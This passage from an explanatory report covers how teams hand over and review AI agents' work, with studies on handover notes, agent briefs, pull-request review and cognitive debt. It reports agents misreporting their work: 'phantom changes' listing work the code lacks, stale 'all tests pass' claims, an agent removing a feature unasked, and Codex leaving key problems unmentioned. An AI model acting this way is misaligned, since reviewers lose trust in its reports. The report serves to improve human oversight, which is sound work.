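Hospitals have begun to use language models to draft these notes. Emergency departments are an obvious place to try this because their handovers to the wards are often spoken and poorly standardised, as Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*. They compared a model's notes with physicians' own. Bishop and colleagues summarise the result: the model's notes could be useful but needed careful safety checks before hospitals relied on them.

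Other studies found similar problems. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write accurate summaries but sometimes invented details or left out clinically relevant ones. On average, individual errors had a low potential for harm. The study looked at visit summaries rather than handover notes, and both models are now very old. Bishop and colleagues also describe a study by Genes and colleagues in which emergency staff reviewed AI-written handover summaries and found omissions and mischaracterisations.

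Chen and colleagues had more encouraging results when they introduced AI-drafted nursing handovers at several hospitals in Taiwan. Nurses saved time on paperwork. The hospitals restricted what the model could be asked to do and required a nurse to verify every note.

Checking a draft catches errors better than omissions. A nurse who reads that a patient is allergic to penicillin can look it up, but if the draft leaves the allergy out, nothing on the page prompts the nurse to check. Ana would have the same trouble with a draft that never mentioned the two clinics. She can partly get around this by first writing down five things Chen must know, then opening the draft and looking for them.

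In a study by Yang and colleagues that Bishop and colleagues cite, junior doctors preparing a handover were more likely to rely on memory when information took longer to look up, and they made more errors as a result. Ana should have the code's output open while she writes so that she doesn't have to rely on memory.

### Briefing an agent that joins a team

An agent sometimes has to join work that several people have been discussing for weeks. *Grounding Collaborative Agents in Group Cognition* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) calls the preparation for this *group briefing*. The agent receives a request, such as help preparing a project handoff, and the team's messages up to a certain date. It then writes a brief on what it needs to know before it joins in.

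An accurate brief is hard to write because facts about a team are spread over many messages. For example, someone offers to do a job, and two days later someone else accepts the offer on one condition. A brief that reports the offer as an assignment is wrong, and so is one that assumes everyone read an announcement because someone posted it.

The benchmark has 1,351 requests and 9,975 points that a good brief should contain. Some points concern the past, such as decisions and responsibilities. Others concern trouble ahead (*friction*) or opportunities to coordinate better. A problem counted as friction only if messages before the cutoff date showed signs of it and later messages, which the agent couldn't see, showed that it occurred. A language model judged whether each brief contained each point, giving full, half or no credit.

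Tan and colleagues tested nine models with a method called GroupBrief, in which the model searches the messages repeatedly, following up on what it finds, and then writes the brief. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Past state | Friction | Opportunities | All points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45% | 17% | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
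| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 35% | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% | 35% | 47% | 53% |

Even the best models missed nearly two thirds of the friction. In Chen's case, this would be like an agent correctly reporting the failed date conversion from June but not adding that the older files will probably fail in the same way. Giving the model more to read didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4-mini reached 25% coverage when given the message history directly, compared with 33% with the repeated searches.

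Incomplete briefs still seemed to help. In simulated collaborations, a judging model preferred the agent with a GroupBrief brief to the same agent without one in 59% to 68% of the comparisons that gave a consistent verdict, counting a tie as half. Briefs that covered more points weren't always more useful. With GPT-5.4-mini, a memory system called Hindsight covered slightly fewer points than GroupBrief, but the agent with a Hindsight brief beat the agent without one slightly more often.

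Coverage for one model rose from 38% to 51% on a set of 289 requests when improved instructions told it to describe, for each piece of work, the earlier practice, the current position, any proposed change, conditions still to be met, and objections. This is also a sensible outline for a brief written by a person. The scoring model checked for similar elements, so part of the gain may come from matching the scoring criteria, but the improved briefs also did somewhat better in the simulations.

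Language models generated all the teams and their messages, and no person checked the reference points. Real teams leave more unsaid. The coverage score gives no credit for a point whether its core facts are missing or false, so an agent that doesn't know them loses nothing by guessing. A false statement can score worse than a missing one only for supporting details. By contrast, Bishop and colleagues' scoring could penalize a wrong guess four times as heavily as an omission. Anyone using coverage to choose a briefing tool should count the tool's false statements separately.

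### Ana's note to Chen

Ana writes this note on Thursday evening, after her self-test, so she knows about the two clinics and the outdated definition. The details are invented.

> To Chen, from Ana, 4 June: The analysis is yours from Monday. It's usable but has a known fault. The 18% fall in missed appointments after the texts began covers only 12 of the 14 clinics, because the agent (version 4.1) couldn't convert two clinics' dates and carried on without them. The report wrongly gives 14 clinics and defines "missed" as no-shows only, so please don't let your agent copy either error. I also count late cancellations as missed, because a clinic manager told me by phone that they cost the clinic as much as a no-show. Without them the fall is 15%. I dropped last winter because a strike closed several clinics. The decision records have the details, and you can ask me about the strike or the call.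 Patients need to be matched by name and phone number together, because either alone mixes up relatives. The code counts a same-day rebooking as kept, but I had assumed it counted as missed, and we haven't decided which is right. I haven't checked whether small clinics carry as much weight as large ones, and I'm only guessing that the two clinics have just a date problem. By Monday morning I'll correct the report, tell Ben and get a decision on same-day rebookings. Your first task is to fix the two clinics' dates and rerun the analysis, after which the table of appointments per clinic should have 14 rows and no zeros. Then please add the second year, using the same definition of "missed". If the older files won't convert either, please stop the agent and list the clinics affected. Before you start a session, please write back how you'll count late cancellations and how many clinics you expect.

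Chen can read this in about two minutes. An agent could draft the state and the dead ends from the trajectory, and Ana could check them against it, but only Ana can add the phone call and the strike. The dead ends get their own heading because they are easy to forget once something works. Bishop and colleagues cite case studies of workplaces without a standard handover sheet, in which a chief executive complained that employees kept solving the same problems on every shift.

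The doubts are the part Ana is most likely to cut, because they make the work look less finished. But they limit the damage if she is wrong. Chen will check whether it is "only a date problem" because Ana listed that as a doubt. Under "State", it would have seemed settled.

The note can't include choices that Ana never noticed. Before adding the second year, Chen could spend twenty minutes having a new agent session list the choices it finds in the code, then compare that list with the note.

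Ana can't finish the handover on Thursday, because it ends with a request for a reply and Chen is away until Monday. If Chen writes back "no-shows only, 14 clinics", Ana can correct the definition in one message. Without the reply, she might not learn of the mistake until the figure had changed from 18% to 11%.

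## Reviewing AI work one did not direct

On Monday Chen writes back that late cancellations count as missed and that there should be 14 clinics, then starts a new agent session to fix the two clinics' dates. By noon the agent has prepared a pull request that changes three files. The agent's description reads: "Fixed date conversion for two clinics. All 14 clinics now load. All tests pass." The estimated fall in missed appointments is now 17% instead of 18%. Ben has to approve or reject the change. He was in neither session, and he can't count on Chen to answer everything, because people who direct an agent may know less about its code than they think.

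### What a reviewer has to find out

In 2018 Pascarella and colleagues analysed 900 discussion threads from code reviews and sorted the reviewers' questions into seven *information needs*. In *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues add four that matter especially for agents' work and assess how far a trajectory can meet each of the eleven. The table's last column follows their assessment. The columns for the code and the description are a rougher judgment of what each usually contains.

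| Need | Ben's question | Code | Description | Trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative solutions | Is there a better way to read these dates? | No | If the author lists them | Partly: edits the agent tried and undid |
| Correct understanding | Have I understood what this does? | Partly | Partly | Partly: the agent's stated reasoning |
| Rationale | Why this fix? | Rarely | Often | Partly: the agent's stated reasons |
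| Code context | What else uses these dates? | Partly | Rarely | Partly: files the agent read but didn't change |
| Necessity | Was there a fault to fix? | No | Only as a claim | Partly: whether something failed before the first edit |
| Specialised expertise | Who knows enough to judge this? | No | No | No |
| Splitting | Should this be two changes? | Partly | Partly | Partly: which edits served which goal |
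| Verification (added) | What did anyone check, and how? | Partly | Only as a claim | Partly: each test run and its result |
| Impact and completeness (added) | What could break, and what is missing? | Partly | Rarely | Partly: whether the agent looked for other uses |
| Match between description and code (added) | Is the description true? | Only by comparing the two | Only by comparing the two | Partly: claims set against recorded steps |
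| Provenance (added) | Which agent and model, and what instructions? | No | Sometimes | Yes |

Even the single "yes" means only that the information is there. Estes and colleagues think agents have made five of the needs harder to meet: necessity, splitting, verification, the match between description and code, and provenance. An agent's own description is a poor source for all five because the agent is reporting on itself.

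Ben lacks specialised expertise, which no log can supply because it requires a person's judgment. Reviewers in this position ask for help or ask to bring in someone else. Ben has never worked in a clinic, so he can't tell whether it is reasonable to count a same-day rebooking as kept. The trajectory shows that the code does this, and perhaps the agent's reason, but he can't judge whether that reason is good. The trajectory also lacks the clinic manager's view, because nobody asked for it. Provenance would tell him who made the choice, but that person may not be the right one to judge it. Tufano (2026), in *Code Review is a Conversation*, argues that AI review assistants should therefore pass some decisions to a person with the authority or knowledge to make them, and keep quiet when they have little to add.

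### How people review agents' pull requests now

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Agents alone reviewed another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. This suggests that people are not careless towards agents' work in particular, but the reviews themselves differed. Instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, made up 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% of those on human-written ones. Among the pull requests that got any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's.

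These figures cover only the traces reviewers leave. A change counts as unreviewed if someone reads every line and approves it without comment, but as reviewed by a human if someone glances at it and types "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

When people do discuss an agent's code, they go back and forth slightly more. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Conversations in which people reviewed agents' code had 11.8% more rounds than those in which people reviewed human-written code. The average for human-written code was 1.76 rounds, so the increase is small, about one extra round in every five conversations. It is also based on only 6,519 conversations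 about agents' code. Some of the extra rounds were wasted. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move part of a change into a separate pull request, and the reviewer then learned that it couldn't create one.

Reviewers also asked fewer questions to understand agents' code. Such questions opened 17% of conversations about agents' code, compared with 31% of those about human-written code. Agents' changes may have been simpler, or reviewers may have seen little point in asking an agent why it had done something. If the second explanation is right, teams are losing some of the knowledge that review used to spread.

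With an AI reviewer, Ben would still have to ask about reasons himself, because more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggested edits, compared with 56.5% of people's, though they may find a bot easier to ignore even when it is right. AI reviewers rarely examined agents' code in this dataset, and in 94% of the 928 cases where they did, the agent was reviewing its own work.

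### Who bears the cost

An agent reduces the work of producing a change but not the work of judging it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, of whom 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

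Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the work left to reviewers when code arrives without reasons, checks or a person responsible for it. Even a correct change can carry a lot of this debt. If Chen saves twenty minutes by not explaining the fix, Ben may spend longer than that working it out, because he doesn't have the context from the session.

Most respondents were open to AI-written work, but they wanted a limited scope, evidence beyond automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports on 239 practitioners, presumably the same ones. Most of them initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and they paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent. They stopped reviews for nearly the same technical reasons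 as with human-written code. Both papers rely on self-reports, and people who felt overloaded may have been more inclined to respond.

Some projects have responded by setting rules for AI use. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement, and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

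### When the description doesn't match the code

Ben will probably read the description first, and it may be wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored each one from 0 to 1, adding up three parts:

- whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed (30%)
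- whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, are among those changed (40%)
- whether its wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix (30%)

A total score below 0.61 counted as a severe mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored that low. A description with full marks for length and task but none for file types scores 0.6, just low enough to count. One with no marks for length but full marks for the rest scores 0.7, so it does not count.

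The score is therefore crude. On 600 pull requests that two researchers had labelled by hand, about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false, and it missed 45% of the real ones. If those error rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%, though this correction is rough because the hand-labelled sample wasn't a simple random one. Mismatch rates also varied between agents, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, in versions that are now old.

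Gong and colleagues then sorted by hand 432 full or partial mismatches into eight kinds. The most common, at 45.4%, was the *phantom change*, in which the description lists work that the code doesn't contain. An example would be if Chen's pull request read "added tests for both clinics' date formats" but included no such tests. This is worse than not mentioning tests at all, because Ben has less reason to check for tests he believes are there. In another 22.0%, the description left out a significant part of the change, and 18.8% had boilerplate or unfinished text. The other five kinds made up about 14%.

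| | Little or no mismatch | Severe mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 22,841 | 406 |
| Accepted | 80.0% | 28.3% |
| Average time to merge, if accepted | 16.0 hours | 55.8 hours |
| Average number of comments | 0.64 | 0.37 |

Mismatched pull requests still did worse after the researchers adjusted for size, task type and agent. The evidence that they took longer to merge is weaker than it looks, because only 115 severely mismatched pull requests were merged, and 77 of those came from OpenAI Codex, the only agent with a significant difference in merge time. Much of the extra 40 hours was probably spent waiting, since reviewers commented less on these pull requests, though the researchers describe the time as wasted.

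The descriptions may not explain the low acceptance rate either. More than half of the 406 pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and people accepted 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the change isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). That suggests some of these pull requests were unfinished, and nobody would have merged them even with accurate descriptions. The advice is still worth following, since it takes seconds. A third quick check is whether the description seems too short for the amount of code.

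### The full trajectory

Researchers have proposed several ways to give reviewers more than the code and its description. The simplest is to give them everything. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI reviewers in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in ten Python projects. The projects' official tests, which the reviewers didn't see, showed that 101 attempts were faulty, most often because something was missing. Six older or smaller models then judged the attempts from different kinds of evidence.

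The full trajectory was not the best aid for any of the six reviewers, judged by how many faulty attempts they caught and how many correct ones they rejected. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of the omissions with it. The code alone was no better. When shown only the code, Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, accepted all nine attempts with omissions in a preliminary set.

One of the faulty attempts shows why reading more may not help. The issue was whether a database filter should refuse values other than true and false. The agent put a check in the right place and added a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepted 1. A reader who followed the agent's every step would probably have found each one sensible.

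Guo and colleagues also organised the evidence into changed code, requirements and possible omissions, without checking any of it. This mostly made the reviewers more suspicious. On the preliminary set, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty attempts but also rejected 86% of the correct ones. When given the results of the official tests, GPT-4.1 and one other model judged all 122 remaining attempts correctly. Ben will never have a complete set of correct tests, and he would have little need to review the work if he did. But the result suggests that he should run a check that settles a specific doubt before he reads more.

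People might make better use of a trajectory than these models did, or they might give up on page three.

### Summaries that cite their steps

Estes and colleagues propose a short summary, extracted from the trajectory, that cites the source step for each item. Fixed rules pick out the files the agent read, its edits, the edits it undid and its test runs. A second program confirms that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text. The summary labels the agent's reasoning as the agent's explanation, so readers don't mistake it for observed fact. It also leaves out passwords and anything else unsuitable for colleagues.

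For Chen's pull request, one item might read "six tests passed (step 31)". Ben could click through and see the output. The program only confirms that step 31 contains those words, so Ben still has to decide whether the six tests mean anything.

The hard part is choosing what to put in. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether AI models can find the consequential choices that an agent never showed its user. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

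- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's task document. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in each project without causing any existing test to fail. The model has to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions, cut off before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model has to work out which choice the user was about to object to.

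FeedbackTrace comes closest to Ben's problem. It used language models to score, from 0 to 1, how well eight other models' answers matched the user's later objection. The eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 when they read the original record. When the researchers grouped the evidence by activity and linked it to the source, scores rose for seven of the eight, but the best was still only 0.52.

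The three models tested on both short and long sessions did worse on the long ones. Given the original record, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. Grouping the evidence raised the second figure by about 11 percentage points. So a model that summarises a long afternoon's work for Ben may well leave out the one choice he would have objected to, and he should treat the summary as a starting point.

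### Visual comparisons

A map can show the structure of a change faster than text can. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that draws a program's components and the connections between them, and marks what an agent added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week.

Rasoi was good at showing whether a change had happened. One developer had asked an agent to split a program into modules and saw no new modules on the map, which is how a phantom change would look. Another noticed a "−1" and discovered that the agent had removed an audio warning without being asked. Ten of the 12 said that Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding, but only two said it made them trust the agent more.

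The study had no comparison group, and nobody tested whether the developers' judgments were correct. Confidence alone isn't reassuring, because people in an earlier study became more confident in their mistakes when a display marked requirements with ticks. A map of components also can't show the fault in the database filter, because the filter was in the right place and connected to the right things. Two tables of appointments per clinic and month, one from before the fix and one from after, would be more useful to Ben.

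### Reasons before code

Reviewers could also start with the problem and look at code later. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, designed such a process for contributions from outside a project, where a maintainer can't trust the contributor's agent:

1. The contributor works on the change with an agent as usual.
2. An agent turns the code, tests and cleaned trajectory into a short package that covers the problem, the reasons, the evidence and the rejected options. The contributor confirms it.
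3. The project's maintainers decide whether they want the change.
4. If they do, the project's own agent writes the code again, under the project's rules.
5. Someone checks that the new code does what the package describes, and the maintainers review it in the normal way.

This separates two decisions that reviewers usually make together: whether the idea is good and whether this code is good. Zhang and Sun considered attaching the trajectory, but it may contain abandoned conclusions, private details and text that could mislead another agent. Attaching it also moves the reading burden without reducing it.

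They acknowledge that the process adds work and is too heavy for small fixes. The project's agent will also make its own unstated choices when it rewrites the code, and the contributor's testing doesn't cover those. So far the process has been tested only in a simulated trial with seven pull requests that projects had already merged.

A team of three could adopt the useful part with little effort. Before her first session, Ana could have sent Ben half a page with the question, the definition of a missed appointment and the clinics to include. He might have asked about late cancellations before any code existed. But he wouldn't have learned about the failed date conversion, which hadn't happened yet.

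### What human reviewers have tried

No controlled study has tested any of these remedies with people reviewing AI work that a colleague directed. The tests of full trajectories and of AgentMonBench used AI reviewers. The developers who used Rasoi mostly examined changes by their own agents, though one used it on a collaborator's large pull request to get an overview before deciding which parts to read closely.

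The closest evidence on summaries comes from a small study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. People caught more wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions than with a flowchart, though on different tasks. This mildly supports organising a summary around the reviewer's questions.

Estes and colleagues plan a test that nobody has run yet. Each reviewer would see the code alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted summary, and the main measure would be how often reviewers approve an incorrect change. Until someone runs the test, a team that adopts one of these remedies should keep a few known errors for testing its own reviewers.

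### "All tests pass"

Ben could accept the last sentence of Chen's description or spend 15 minutes examining it. His four questions follow Estes and colleagues' list of what a reviewer should know about a check. The findings in this example are invented.

| Question | What the trajectory shows | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which tests? | Six: four old ones and two new ones | Ben has to read six short tests |
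| Who wrote them? | Ana's agent wrote the old ones on Thursday; Chen's agent wrote the new ones today | The new ones may share any misunderstanding in the fix |
| Did they run after the last edit? | They ran at step 31, and the agent changed the date conversion again at step 34 | The result belongs to an earlier version |
| Do they exercise the change? | The log doesn't settle this | Ben has to run them on the old code |

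He first reruns all six tests on the final version, and they pass. Then he runs them on the code from before Chen's session. The four old tests pass again, so they would have passed whether or not the agent had fixed anything. The two new ones fail on the old code, as they should. Guo and colleagues kept a test only if it met this condition.

So two tests do exercise the change. Ben reads them and finds that they convert 25/12/2025 and 31/01/2026. Both dates can be read only one way, because there is no month 25 or 31. He tries 03/04/2026, which these clinics write for 3 April, and the code returns 4 March because it reads the month first whenever that gives a valid date.

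This mistake would change 132 dates a year, which are the first twelve days of each month except those, such as 4 April, on which the day and month are the same. At the two clinics, more than a third of appointments are probably on the wrong date, and some from before the texts began are now dated after. The checks in Ana's handover note also pass, since all 14 clinics load and none shows zero appointments, but the 17% is still wrong.

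Ben caught the error because he knew that people write dates both ways. A log can't supply that kind of expertise, and he might have missed an error in something he knew less about.

Even a good test is weaker evidence than it seems. Guo and colleagues had a model write tests for 121 attempted code changes and kept only the tests that failed on the old code. When one of these tests passed on the new code, the change was correct 30% of the time, compared with 26% across all the attempts. When one failed, the change was faulty 82% of the time, compared with 74% overall. Some of the generated tests were too strict and others too lenient. SilentSwap shows that a project's existing tests can also miss changes to documented behaviour. Such tests passed with all 500 of its changes, although the researchers chose the changes for that reason.

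Chen could have spared Ben most of this by writing: "Six tests pass on the final version. The agent wrote two of them today, and the other four don't cover the new date formats. I haven't tried dates where the day is 12 or lower." Someone who notices that gap will usually test those dates.

### Research, analysis and writing

Nearly all this evidence comes from open-source software, where reviewers and contributors may be strangers, whereas Ben can walk over and ask Chen. The percentages on unreviewed work and merging times are therefore weak evidence about a team like his. The information needs should apply better, because they concern understanding a piece of work and the reasons for it. For Ben, "code context" includes the clinics' records and any earlier analyses.

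Outside software, reviewers mainly lose easy, decisive checks. Ben can see exactly which lines of code changed and run them on made-up dates, but he can't test the 17% itself because nobody knows the right answer. With a written report, he can compare two drafts but has nothing to run.

Misleading checks occur in research work as well as in ordinary programming. Sun and colleagues adapted five cases from problems that others had documented in automated research. In one, an agent's tests of its connection to an outside service passed because they reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. In another, a model's score rose because it had been trained on data meant for checking it. The coding agent Codex didn't tell the user about the key problem in any of the five cases, but it did after the researchers added a review step that searched the record for evidence. Because the cases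 were selected, they don't show how often such failures occur.

Nobody appears to have counted phantom changes in reports or research papers, where they could be harder to catch. The reader of a pull request can check the description against the code, but the reader of a report often has only the report. The clinics, for example, would have had only the report to go on when they read "14 clinics".

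The four questions about tests can be adapted to other kinds of work, though no study has tried them there:

| Question | Analysis: "the result is robust" | Writing: "all sources checked" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which checks? | Which other definitions and periods did the agent try? | Which claims did it check, and against the full source or a summary? |
| Who chose them? | Did the agent pick which results to report? | Did the agent that wrote the passage also check it? |
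| After the last edit? | Before or after the two clinics went in? | Before or after the last rewording? |
| Do they exercise the change? | Would any result look different if the dates were wrong? | Does the source support this claim, or does it merely exist? |

A written report can have sound citations and still answer the wrong question, as happened with Wen and colleagues' question about bleeding after tonsil surgery. A reviewer should therefore read the original request before the report and note what a full answer would have to cover.

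## Restoring a team's understanding over weeks and months

Ben's review in June stopped a wrong figure from reaching the clinics. Suppose Chen then fixed the dates, the clinics found the report useful, and the three colleagues kept adding to it. By September they have run 15 more agent sessions. One clinic asks them to leave out video appointments, which make up about 1% of the total. Chen's agent makes a small change and all the tests pass. But the estimated reduction in missed appointments shrinks from 13% to 9%, and none of the three can explain why.

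In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, the software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) describes a student team in much the same position. The students were building a product for an entrepreneurship course, and by week eight even simple changes broke things in unexpected places. They blamed messy code. When Storey went through the problem with them, nobody could explain certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

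### Three debts

Storey separates three problems that a team can easily mistake for one another:

| Debt | Where it is | What it limits | Ana's team in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | The code | How easily the system can change | Two scripts read dates in different ways |
| Cognitive | People | How well the team can reason about a change | Nobody knows why the estimate moved |
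| Intent | Missing or outdated documents | Whether people and agents can tell what the system is for | No record explains why video appointments ever counted |

Each debt can add to the others. If nobody wrote down the reasons, newcomers can't form an accurate picture of the system, and people without that picture tend to write worse code, which is harder to understand. But a team can have one debt without the rest. The software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *The Intent Debt* (2026) that someone can understand a system completely while its purpose is written down nowhere. Ana was in that position with the strike until she recorded it.

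The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An agent could tidy the two date scripts in an afternoon, but the three colleagues would still not know why the estimate changed. The student team is only one case, though, with no comparison team working without AI. Storey also accepts that the students' code may have been messy.

### Naur's view of programming

Storey's idea of cognitive debt goes back to the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' "theory" of how the program deals with some part of the world. People who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how best to change the program when the world changes. If a patient joins a video appointment 20 minutes late, someone with the theory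 of Ana's analysis can work out whether that counts as missed, because they know the rule is about wasted clinic time.

Naur thought that documents couldn't fully convey this knowledge. In one of his examples, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it and had the full code, extensive notes on the design, and advice from the original group. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities the notes discussed at length and would have ruined the design. The original programmers spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without guidance from the original group. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

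Naur held that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and preferred to let a new team solve the problem afresh. His evidence was his own experience and what others had told him. In the compiler case, good documents were not enough for one capable group. That doesn't prove that documents can never be enough, but it does support having newcomers work alongside people who know the system. If Ana took another job, a month of overlap with her successor would probably help more than another twenty pages of notes.

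Rewriting a program from scratch takes much less work with agents than it did in 1985. Storey suggests having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or design elements to help the team rebuild its understanding. This can only work if people pay close attention to the new design, because otherwise they will end up with another program they don't understand.

### How far the debt metaphor holds

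Unlike a loan, cognitive debt has no fixed amount, lender or due date. A team owes the understanding that its later work will need, so the amount depends on what that work turns out to be. If the clinics drop the report in October, Ana's team may never need that understanding. The burden falls on whoever has to change or defend the work, who may be a successor who got none of the time saved.

The debt metaphor also wrongly suggests that a team can always restore its understanding later. Storey notes that the reasons for decisions are hard, and sometimes impossible, to recover afterwards. A team can also lose understanding without taking shortcuts, because people forget things and change jobs.

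Nobody has a direct measure of the debt. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) propose tracking how long a team takes to recover from failures, how often its changes fail, and what share of a system's rules have no known reason. If Ana's code contains 40 rules and the team can give reasons for 26, the share with no known reason is 35%. This is useful to know, but the team might have a written reason for every rule and still not understand how the rules interact.

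Some programmers object that cognitive debt is just a new name for poor engineering. In a blog post replying to such comments, Storey (2026) agrees in principle that clear specifications, reviews and tests should prevent the loss of understanding. But she argues that AI changes the incentives, because producing code takes less effort while understanding it still takes time. This is plausible, but the studies here don't compare how fast similar teams lose understanding with and without AI. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain. The question was about individuals rather than teams, and many developers could probably have said the same about code they once copied from a website.

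People can also overestimate how far their understanding has fallen behind. The developer Martin Alderson has an agent quiz him about his projects, and usually finds that he understands more than he feared. So a team that feels lost should test itself before it sets aside a week to catch up.

### Signs that a team has lost track

The first five signs below are Storey's, and the last two come from an account in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues. Each sign can also have other causes.

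| Sign | In Ana's team | Another possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People avoid changing part of the system | Chen works around the date scripts | The code is messy but well understood |
| Changes have unexpected results | The estimate drops to 9% | An ordinary bug |
| Newcomers start slowly despite the documents | A new analyst can't tell what "missed" covers | The subject is hard |
| People lose track of who knows what | Ben asks an agent about the strike | Someone has just changed jobs |
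| Only one person understands an important part | Only Ana can explain the rule on late cancellations | Sensible specialisation, while she is there to ask |
| Reviews become shallower | Ben checks that the tests pass and stops | The changes have become simpler |
| People paste errors into a chat without first guessing the cause | Chen does this with every failed run | The errors are trivial |

A quick check is to ask two people separately to explain the same part of the system. If both explanations match the code, the problem is probably not the team's understanding.

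### What practitioners report

The review by Tavantzis and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the broadest collection of accounts so far. The researchers searched Google, blogging platforms and forums between May and September 2026, followed up references, used an AI model to search for more, and added items they had saved. Of 135 candidates, 92 met their criteria and 76 also scored at least 5 out of 10 for quality. These included 58 articles by practitioners, 11 by companies or vendors, and five preprints.

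The accounts describe a loss of understanding that goes unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, until someone has to change or explain something. One writer contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. The researchers also suspect a loop in which people who have lost track of a system come to depend more on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, though they note that nobody has studied this systematically.

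Tavantzis and colleagues don't report how many sources made each point, because people who blog about AI aren't typical of all developers. The sources' accounts can't show how common cognitive debt is or whether a remedy works. They also aren't independent of Storey, who is one of the review's nine authors and whose posts are among the sources. For instance, the review credits one source with suggesting that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. Storey (2026) suggested the same thing, in nearly the same words, in the February blog post that helped popularize the term "cognitive debt".

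### Five repair practices

Nearly all the evidence for these practices is expert opinion, and Tavantzis and colleagues leave testing them to future research. The costs are rough guesses for a team of three.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question loop | Unstated disagreements and missing reasons | About 2¼ working hours per session | Expert opinion, and one team that researchers observed |
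| Walkthrough by someone who didn't write the code | Knowledge held by one person | 3 working hours for one part of the system | Expert opinion |
| Regular review | Loss that nobody notices while things work | About 3 working hours a quarter | Expert opinion |
| Limit on the size of changes | Changes too large to understand | More reviews, and slower delivery | Expert opinion |
| Comprehension check before merging | Authors who can't explain their own changes | 10 to 20 minutes per change | Expert opinion; experiments show gaps in understanding, but didn't test the check |

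In a question loop, an agent interviews people. The software writer Martin Fowler describes two uses in Fowler (2026), in *Interrogatory LLM*. The agent can draw out what someone knows and write it up, or it can take an existing document and question an expert to find out whether it is accurate. People often find reviewing a document hard, so Fowler thinks a conversation may work better. Ana's team could run a loop like this:

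1. The agent reads the code, the report and the decision records, and looks up any facts it can find there.
2. It asks one question that only people can settle, such as whether a video appointment wastes clinic time if the patient never joins.
3. All three write down an answer before anyone speaks.
4. They compare answers and settle the question, or name someone to find out.
5. One of them records the decision and the reason, including anything said aloud that the agent didn't receive.
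6. At the end, the agent restates what they agreed, and waits for confirmation before changing anything.

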